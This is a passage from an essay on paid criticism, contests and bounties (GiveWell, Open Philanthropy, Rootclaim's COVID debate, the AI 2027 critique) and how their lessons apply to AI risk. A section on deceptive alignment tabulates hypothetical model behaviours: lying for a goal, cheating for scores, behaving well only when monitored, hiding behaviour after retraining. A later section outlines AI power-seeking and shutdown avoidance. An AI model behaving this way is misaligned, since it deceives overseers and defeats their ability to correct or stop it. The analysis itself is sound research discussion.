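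The two groups agreed more about the distant future. The median participant in each group gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work. The sceptics put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. But the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

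Given these answers, the tournament's scores are only limited evidence about risk. The sceptics were already nearly sure that powerful AI would arrive this century, so AI's faster progress on mathematics tests leaves most of their case intact. It does weaken one of their arguments, that 2100 is too soon for AI to become dangerous enough to wipe out humanity.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a small study whose organisers deliberately chose participants who disagreed with one another. The organisers did not ask what participants would believe if several surprising things happened together, which might explain much more of the disagreement than any single question. They wrote that they had hoped to find better questions, and they invited readers to suggest some.

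Other academic opponents who work together also find it hard to change their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked this way. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated, often because they had learned when each theory held without giving up their own.

### A $100,000 debate about COVID-19

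Rootclaim, an organisation backed by the entrepreneur Saar Wilf, estimates probabilities for disputed events, such as who carried out chemical attacks in Syria. It concluded that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on Rootclaim's conclusions. According to Scott Alexander's *Practically-A-Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten, he was willing to wait for the answer if events would eventually reveal it, and otherwise to debate anyone on video before judges both sides accepted.

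Peter Miller, who was not a public figure, accepted and argued for zoonosis, meaning that the virus passed to people from animals. The origin of COVID-19 is a past event, but it happened only once, and much of the evidence that might settle the question is lost or private.

*Did CoViD-19 come from a lab* explains that the two sides agreed on two judges and debated in three sessions. The videos last more than 17 hours. The judges, a microbiologist and an applied mathematician, both decided for Miller.

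Wilf was still unpersuaded after losing the debate, and in Wilf (2024), *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, he blamed the way the judges had handled each side's estimates of how strongly the evidence favoured its own explanation. He wrote that Rootclaim had kept its estimates moderate to be fair to zoonosis, while Miller had used extreme ones. When the judges could not tell who was right, he argued, they ended up with something like an average, which the extreme figures dominated.

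An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose Rootclaim says one piece of evidence favours a lab leak by 10 to 1, and Miller says it favours neither side. Miller says another piece favours zoonosis by 10,000 to 1, and Rootclaim says it favours neither. A judge who can't decide between them might take the geometric mean of their two figures each time, which gives √10, or about 3 to 1, for a lab leak and √10,000, or 100 to 1, for zoonosis. Together these favour zoonosis by about 32 to 1, although the judge has trusted both sides equally.

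The danger Wilf complained about is therefore real, but the judges might still have reached the same verdict if Miller had been more moderate, because they also heard many hours of argument about the evidence. Extreme numbers can also make a debater look foolish. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, Alexander wrote that many readers had held Miller's odds against him, and that Miller had since convinced him the odds were not serious.

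Miller could veto proposed judges for the debate, which entrants to GiveWell's and Open Philanthropy's contests could not do. But agreeing on judges can take longer than the debate. Alexander and Wilf once discussed a bet about vitamin D and COVID-19 but never settled the terms. When Alexander wrote, a similar bet between Wilf and Steve Kirsch, a wealthy opponent of vaccines, had been stuck for a year on the choice of judges.

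Debates may persuade the audience more than the loser. Two people who followed this one wrote online that they had thought a lab leak likely beforehand and put it below 10% afterwards. They chose to watch and to write about it, so they may not be typical. The verdict settled who won the money but did not make the origin of the virus any easier to check.

### What would count as evidence of deceptive alignment?

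All four obstacles appear in David Wheaton's prize-winning claim about transformative AI. His *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* defines deceptive alignment narrowly. The AI must have acquired a goal during training that resembles but differs from the one its developers intended, and it must be cooperating so that it can pursue that goal later.

An ordinary lie doesn't meet this definition, and neither does cheating to earn a better score in training. Wheaton thought such cheating was a much more plausible source of danger, but he left it out of his argument. Someone could therefore report alarming dishonesty in a model without contradicting him.

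One person's estimate of a risk can be far higher than another's. In *A dialogue on deceptive alignment risks*, an invented sceptic puts the chance of deceptive alignment at 0.1% to 1% and complains about the lack of evidence, while an invented advocate puts it at 40%. The advocate argues that people under pressure to be selected, such as job seekers and politicians, often hide their real motives.

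Wheaton first posted the essay in February 2023, according to EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023), so models from 2025 and 2026 could provide evidence he did not have. The table lists results that testers might get from such a model. The interpretations are inferences from each side's argument, and Wheaton and his critics may not have endorsed them.

| Possible result | Wheaton's side | The other side |
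|---|---|---|
| The model behaves well in every test | As expected | Also as expected, since a deceptive model would behave well |
| It lies to achieve a goal that testers gave it | The goal did not come from training | It can deceive people when it has a reason to |
| It cheats to get a higher score | A different problem | Training can reward dishonesty |
| With no goal from the testers, it behaves well only when it detects monitoring | Serious evidence against the claim, if the model has a lasting goal of its own | Strong support |
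| It understood its developers' aims before it had long-term goals | Supports the argument | Understanding an aim is different from adopting it |

The best evidence against Wheaton would be a model that protected the same unwanted goal across many unrelated tasks, without being prompted to, and behaved differently when it detected monitoring. A single dramatic test would be much less convincing, because language models learn from text that includes many stories about scheming machines, and a model in a contrived scenario may be continuing a familiar plot. Testers would have to change the wording and the setting to see whether the goal persisted.

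Even a convincing result might not settle the argument, because Wheaton's claim is about more powerful AI that does not exist yet. If a company found deceptive behaviour and trained its model to stop, his side could say that developers had caught and fixed the fault, while his opponents could worry that the model had only learned to hide the behaviour better.

Some participants in the 2023 study disagreed in similar ways about METR's tests. Rosenberg and colleagues quote a concerned participant who would be slightly less worried if testers found dangerous abilities by 2030, because this would show that the tests worked. A sceptic pointed out that a model might only barely meet the criteria, and that the discovery would probably prompt more precautions.

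Agreeing on what a test means would not necessarily bring the two sides together either. Suppose one person puts deceptive alignment at 1% and another at 40%. Both then see a test result that they consider ten times as likely if deceptive alignment will occur as if it won't. Each multiplies their odds by ten, so the first person moves from 1% to about 9% and the second from 40% to about 87%. The gap between them doubles from 39 percentage points to about 78.

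Testing Wheaton's reasoning might be more useful than searching for deception. His argument depends on a model understanding its developers' aims before it has long-term goals and knows that it is in training. AI companies can save copies of a model at different stages of training, and testers could examine these copies to check that order. If long-term goals and awareness of training regularly appeared first, Wheaton would lose one of his main reasons for expecting the risk to be low. Even if understanding came first, his opponents would still want evidence that the model had adopted its developers' aims. The companies hold the saved copies, so outsiders would need their permission to run the test.

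## Which lessons carry over to AI risk

The case for using paid dissent on AI risk depends on four premises:

1. Payment brings out criticism that would otherwise stay unsaid.
2. Judges can tell good criticism from bad.
3. The decision owner will act on good criticism.
4. Claims about AI risk resemble software flaws, published errors and charity estimates in these respects.

If all four are true, a funder or AI company that pays people to criticize its views on AI risk should make better decisions as a result. If the fourth is false, the successes in other fields give little reason to expect this.

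### Does payment bring out new criticism?

Google's higher rewards probably brought in more reports of the hardest flaws, and GiveWell's contest attracted health economists, students and people from unrelated fields. The EA Criticism and Red Teaming contest of 2022 received 341 entries. *What I learned from the criticism contest*, by a judge who read 170 of them, reports dozens of new points, although most entrants repeated the same points, some of which dated from 2011.

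But several of the critics with the best-documented effects weren't working for a prize. The Happier Lives Institute criticised GiveWell's deworming estimate before the contest opened, titotal criticised *AI 2027* because it kept spreading, and curl paid nobody for reporting security flaws in 2026. Noah Haber did enter GiveWell's contest, and his essay changed its methods, but GiveWell admitted that people had raised the issue before and that it had never fully addressed the problem. A former GiveWell researcher had written about a similar one.

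The prize therefore got an old criticism answered. An organisation that has invited entries, ranked one first and paid $20,000 for it can't easily ignore that entry, though GiveWell still took a year to reply in full. Getting old criticisms answered may be the more useful effect for AI risk, where people have been repeating many of the main arguments for years.

Prizes may also attract people who can apply a method from one subject to another. Alex Bates won an honourable mention in GiveWell's contest for a review posted in August 2022, before the contest opened. Bates later won a prize from Open Philanthropy for an essay on uncertain inputs in AI forecasts.

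### Can judges recognise good criticism?

An engineer can reproduce a crash and GiveWell can recalculate an estimate, but Open Philanthropy's judges had only their own reactions to go by, and Schukraft conceded that another panel might have chosen differently. The EA contest's judge listed some entries they didn't quite understand, and suspected that their own confusion meant the entries were fundamental. That may be right, but the entries may also have been hard to understand because they were muddled.

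Even without knowing when AGI will arrive, judges can tell when an essay assumes its own conclusion or ignores a published answer. Philosophy examiners routinely make this kind of judgment. This is a good reason to trust judges to find faults in an argument, but a much weaker reason to trust their ranking of essays by how far each one changed their minds.

A funder could measure how much the ranking depends on judges' taste by giving the same entries to two panels that don't confer. If each panel picked six winners at random from 24 finalists, they would agree on 1.5 winners on average (6 × 6 / 24). Agreement on four or five would suggest that the judges were recognising some shared quality, while agreement on only one or two would suggest that the prizes depended mostly on who was judging.

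### Mowshowitz on friendly criticism

Two panels drawn from the same community could agree and share blind spots. Zvi Mowshowitz raised this problem in *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* (2022), which he wrote while the contest was open. He listed 21 assumptions that he thought effective altruists treated as settled, including that people should quantify the good they do and shouldn't favour their own families.

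The organisers said they wanted to reward work that changed their minds about something important, and that judges would look for seven virtues, such as being "constructive and action-relevant". Mowshowitz read this as a hint to suggest improvements without questioning fundamental assumptions. He compared it to a workplace where people may report a problem only if they bring a solution, so many problems go unreported. He also thought that an all-insider panel would discourage anyone with unwelcome news. He conceded that the literal rules allowed fundamental criticism, but objected to what entrants would infer from them.

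Scott Alexander later defended limited contests in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Criticism Of Criticism Of Criticism*. He argued that a new pastor who asks for advice on running a church can reasonably decline to discuss whether God exists, as long as he says so beforehand and has thought about the question responsibly at some point. GiveWell did roughly this, and Arjmand invited people to send broader critiques outside the contest at any time. The defence works less well for Open Philanthropy's AI contest, whose purpose was to challenge the funder's worldview.

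The results partly support Mowshowitz. His essay received only an honourable mention, and one forum reader counted just four of the 31 prize-winning essays as criticism of effective altruism itself. Asking for constructive entries is risky, because in GiveWell's contest it left little room for a critic who merely doubted the count of dispenser users.

Open Philanthropy's contest is evidence against him in one respect, because its insiders gave the prizes to essays more sceptical of AI risk than they were. They also gave two thirds of the marks for changing judges' beliefs, much as he had recommended. Yet the entries apparently changed the judges' beliefs little, so better criteria alone were not enough.

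The set questions still limited what entrants could challenge, because they presupposed that it made sense to argue about the probability of an AI catastrophe. Someone who considered such probabilities meaningless would have struggled to enter. Mowshowitz was right that the discussion was limited, but insiders were more willing to reward disagreement within those limits than he implied.

Mowshowitz later wrote that his essay probably hadn't changed minds and that he wouldn't bother writing it again. A reader disagreed, pointing out that the contest had done nothing to prevent the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. FTX's charitable fund had paid for the contest, according to *Announcing a contest*. The collapse is a weak test of the contest's rules, because no rules would have let outsiders inspect FTX's accounts. Outsiders could, however, have warned against relying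 so heavily on one donor.

### Alexander on specific criticism

Alexander's view was almost the opposite of Mowshowitz's. In Astral Codex Ten's *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism* (2022), he described a psychiatry conference with many sessions on the profession's racism. He thought most psychiatrists would cheerfully agree with that charge, but would get annoyed if someone asked why they prescribed esketamine instead of ordinary ketamine for depression. Unlike the charge of racism, which is aimed at nobody in particular, the ketamine question implies that a specific doctor is failing specific patients.

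He saw the same pattern in effective altruism. Forum users gave broad attacks on the movement hundreds of upvotes, but argued hard over a critique of Open Philanthropy's grants for criminal justice reform, where the reputations of easily identifiable people were at stake. According to the critique, one programme had done much less good than others, and the funder had been slow to stop it.

A graduate student in development economics replied that broad criticisms often summarise specific failures that experts know well but outsiders have never heard of. Alexander accepted this, but denied that effective altruists were only pretending to want criticism.

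ERROR's experience fits his argument, since few authors agreed to have their work checked. Some journal editors have also refused to correct faults that nobody disputes. But GiveWell revised its deworming estimate after a specific criticism, and AI Futures Project fixed its code and paid the critics. Both had invited criticism, and neither had to change its position much. GiveWell's estimate fell by about a tenth, and AI Futures Project kept its view of how AI progress speeds up.

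Resistance to a criticism seems to depend more on what its target would lose by accepting it than on how specific the criticism is. That also explains why broad criticism can be easy to welcome. GiveWell rewarded two essays on its moral weights, which affect nearly every estimate it makes, but doesn't seem to have answered either in detail.

Outsiders who entered Open Philanthropy's contest could not make the kind of criticism Alexander thought would hurt, because the funder had not published how its grants depended on its forecasts. Such a criticism might have been that a particular grant made sense only if AGI arrived by 2035, and that most of the staff expected it later.

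### Will anyone act on it?

It is easy to identify who makes the decisions at curl and GiveWell. AI Futures Project can change its forecast, but it doesn't control what AI companies build or what governments allow. Open Philanthropy controls its own grants, but the companies that train advanced AI make many of the decisions that matter most. Neither Open Philanthropy's contest nor the *AI 2027* bounty committed those companies to anything.

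The EA contest's judge said that a fundamental criticism may hardly change people's minds when they read it, but may make them notice the problem the next time it comes up. After about three years, they may think differently without remembering the essay that started the change. If so, there is reason to be patient, and counting documented changes misses some of the most important effects.

This may well be true, but a funder could say the same of any contest that achieved nothing. A funder could test it by asking its judges every year to estimate the same probabilities and name the arguments they now find most important. Three years after its AI contest, Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published anything like this.

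### A formula error and a claim about power

The fourth premise is true of only some claims about AI risk. The averaging error in the *AI 2027* timelines model was much like a software flaw, because a critic could show Eli Lifland that the code contradicted his own estimates without having to determine when superhuman coders would arrive.

The claim that advanced AI will seek power is very different. The usual argument is that an AI with almost any long-term goal could pursue it better with more money, more computers and nobody able to switch it off. A sufficiently capable AI would therefore try to get these things, even if nobody had told it to. Getting from there to a catastrophe takes several more steps, and someone might estimate them like this (the numbers are invented):

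- Developers build capable AI that pursues long-term goals: 80%.
- If so, some of it has goals they did not intend: 40%.
- If so, it seeks power and people fail to stop it: 25%.

Multiplying the three estimates gives an overall risk of 8% (0.8 × 0.4 × 0.25). If the author had written 80% by mistake, a critic could correct it in a minute. A critic who thinks the 40% estimate should be 4% would cut the overall risk to 0.8%, but couldn't prove the lower estimate by calculation. Another critic might object that "goal" is the wrong word for whatever guides an AI's behaviour, which would undermine all three estimates.

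A bounty works when the critic and the owner already agree on what counts as a fault. The power-seeking argument has some faults of this kind, such as contradictions and misquoted evidence, but most of the disagreement is about its estimates and concepts.

Even a timelines model has parts like this. Mowshowitz concluded that much of the dispute between titotal and the *AI 2027* team was about how closely a model should match past data. Fixing a model may also not change its authors' beliefs. AI Futures Project admitted that it had implemented its accelerating curve in a "quick-and-dirty" way, but said that a separate forecast, much less affected by the problem, had influenced its views more.

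### Eight lessons, two targets

| Lesson | Formula error in a timelines model | Claim that advanced AI will seek power |
|---|---|---|
| Criticise a published model with named inputs | Holds | Holds in part |
| Pay per accepted fault | Holds | Fails |
| Log every suggestion and its fate | Holds | Holds |
| State beforehand what would change a decision | Holds in part | Holds in part |
| Let outsiders judge | Holds | Holds in part |
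| Give critics internal access | Hardly needed if the code is public | Holds in part |
| Reward unsolicited criticism afterwards | Holds | Holds |
| Budget for triage | Holds | Holds, at a higher cost per entry |

Publishing a model lets people check it as thoroughly as they like. One blogger recalled in *The practical value of flawed models* that they had run the *AI 2027* code and switched off the accelerating curve because it looked suspicious, but had missed the full extent of the problem that titotal found. Writing out the power-seeking argument as named steps would similarly let critics say which step they rejected. But people may then argue about the numbers and neglect objections that don't fit any of the steps. Mowshowitz had a similar worry about asking critics to make every claim easy to check.

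Paying critics for each accepted fault fails for the claim that AI will seek power, because the people who believe the claim would also decide whether a critic had refuted it. They would never pay if they were stubborn, and if they were easily swayed they would pay whoever argued most persuasively. They could still offer a bounty for finding bad citations and invalid steps in the argument, as long as nobody treated the absence of such errors as proof that AI will seek power.

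Logging criticism works for both targets because the two sides don't have to agree about who is right. An entry needs only the objection, the owner's answer and any change that followed. The EA contest's judge announced a plan for an "EA Bug Tracker", partly to find out whether critics repeat themselves because nobody listens or because they haven't read the existing answers. Funders who fear that grant applicants would study the log for hints could publish it after awarding the grants. AI Futures Project has done something similar for its forecasts, with posts that grade its predictions for 2025 and explain how its timelines have changed.

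Stating in advance what would change a decision is harder for AI risk than for charity evaluation. GiveWell had a funding bar, but the *AI 2027* forecast wasn't tied to a particular decision. For AI risk in general, the best question in the Forecasting Research Institute's study would have narrowed the expected gap between two typical opponents by only about 5%. AI Futures Project had a similar difficulty with bets, since most of the offers it received depended on whether AI progress would explode in 2027 or 2028.

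A funder could tie its decision to its own beliefs instead of waiting to learn the truth about AI risk. For example, it could promise to move a tenth of its AI budget if the judges' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell below 5% after a contest. Judges who wanted to protect the budget might report higher estimates than they believed, so the funder would need to include some judges with no stake in the budget.

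Outside judges work well when they have something definite to judge. The entrepreneur Guillermo Rauch, for example, will decide Diego Basch's bet against *AI 2027*. In judging the power-seeking claim, however, outsiders would mostly replace the insiders' prior beliefs with their own. Michael Nielsen, who won a second prize in the EA contest, suggested adding a second panel of people strongly opposed to effective altruism, which he thought might reach different conclusions. An essay that both panels rated highly would deserve special attention. But as Mowshowitz acknowledged, only the insiders can say whether an essay changed their minds, so outsiders are better suited to judging whether an objection is sound and still unanswered.

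Internal access would help critics of the power-seeking claim study companies' current AI systems, including the saved copies needed to test Wheaton's reasoning. Critics still couldn't observe more powerful systems that nobody has built. Companies could withdraw access from critics they disliked, so an agreement should guarantee access for a fixed period and the right to publish.

Rewarding criticism after it has been made, as Open Philanthropy did with its award for the forecasting tournament and GiveWell did with its award for the Happier Lives Institute, reaches people who would never enter a contest. The EA contest's judge said the best criticism went unsubmitted because it would have been unseemly for its author to win. A commenter on *Transcript of a Twitter Discussion on EA from June 2022* added that critics who write to a contest's schedule are more likely to share the movement's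 assumptions and suggest small changes. But funders who reward criticism afterwards will tend to choose criticism they already accept. To counter this, they could let outsiders nominate work and publish the nominations they turn down.

Triage takes longer when a submission contains nothing that judges can run to test it. If the EA contest's judge, one of many, spent half an hour on each of 170 entries, the reading took 85 hours, or about two working weeks. Critics can save some of this time by first checking facts with the people whose work they criticise. Lifland read *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* for factual errors before titotal published it, although he disagreed with much of it. Contest organisers could ask entrants to check facts in this way, if staff had time to answer them.

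### The pull towards checkable faults

A funder that applied only the lessons that work best would reward many code corrections and very few challenges to its main assumptions. Suppose a critic has one free week to spend on either finding an error in the code or challenging a main assumption. Each pays $500 if accepted, but the code error has an 80% chance of acceptance and the challenge has a 5% chance. The critic can expect $400 from the first and $25 from the second. To make the expected payments equal, the funder would have to offer $8,000 for the challenge (400 / 0.05). That prize would also attract many weak essays, which judges can't reject by running a script.

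Organisers have good reasons to favour criticism that identifies faults they can check, as GiveWell and Arslan both did. These faults can also matter a great deal. For example, corrections moved one *AI 2027* forecast by more than two years.

Alexander thought that criticizing specific faults was also the best route to fundamental change. Astronomers noticed that Mercury's orbit drifted by about 40 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicted, and Einstein's theory later explained why. Alexander argued that a hundred specific complaints about effective altruism might likewise reveal a broader failure. Some of his readers objected that Einstein had started from thought experiments and used Mercury mainly to persuade other physicists, so someone still had to question the assumptions directly.

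GiveWell's experience partly supports Alexander. After finding that one charity had overcounted its users, GiveWell began to include outside surveys in its water grants. This specific fault led to a general change because it revealed a weakness that other programmes could share. But correcting bugs in a timelines model, however many, would provide no evidence about whether AI will seek power.

The greater danger is false reassurance. Mowshowitz supported the EA contest on condition that it didn't leave people believing that someone had dealt with the deeper criticism. A funder that has paid for 100 corrections could easily assume, wrongly, that it has dealt with the deeper criticism of its views on AI.

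One remedy is to pay critics to examine the assumptions, regardless of what they conclude, as ERROR does with its base fee and the Forecasting Research Institute did with hourly wages. Open Philanthropy could have used the $225,000 it spent on essay prizes to hire 11 critics for two months each at $10,000 a month. It could have given each critic one step of the power-seeking argument to attack, then published their reports with its replies.

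Hired critics may soften their conclusions in the hope of getting more work from the funder. The funder would also be choosing its own critics, so Mowshowitz's complaint about insiders would apply here too. To reduce this problem, the funder could let known opponents choose half of the critics.
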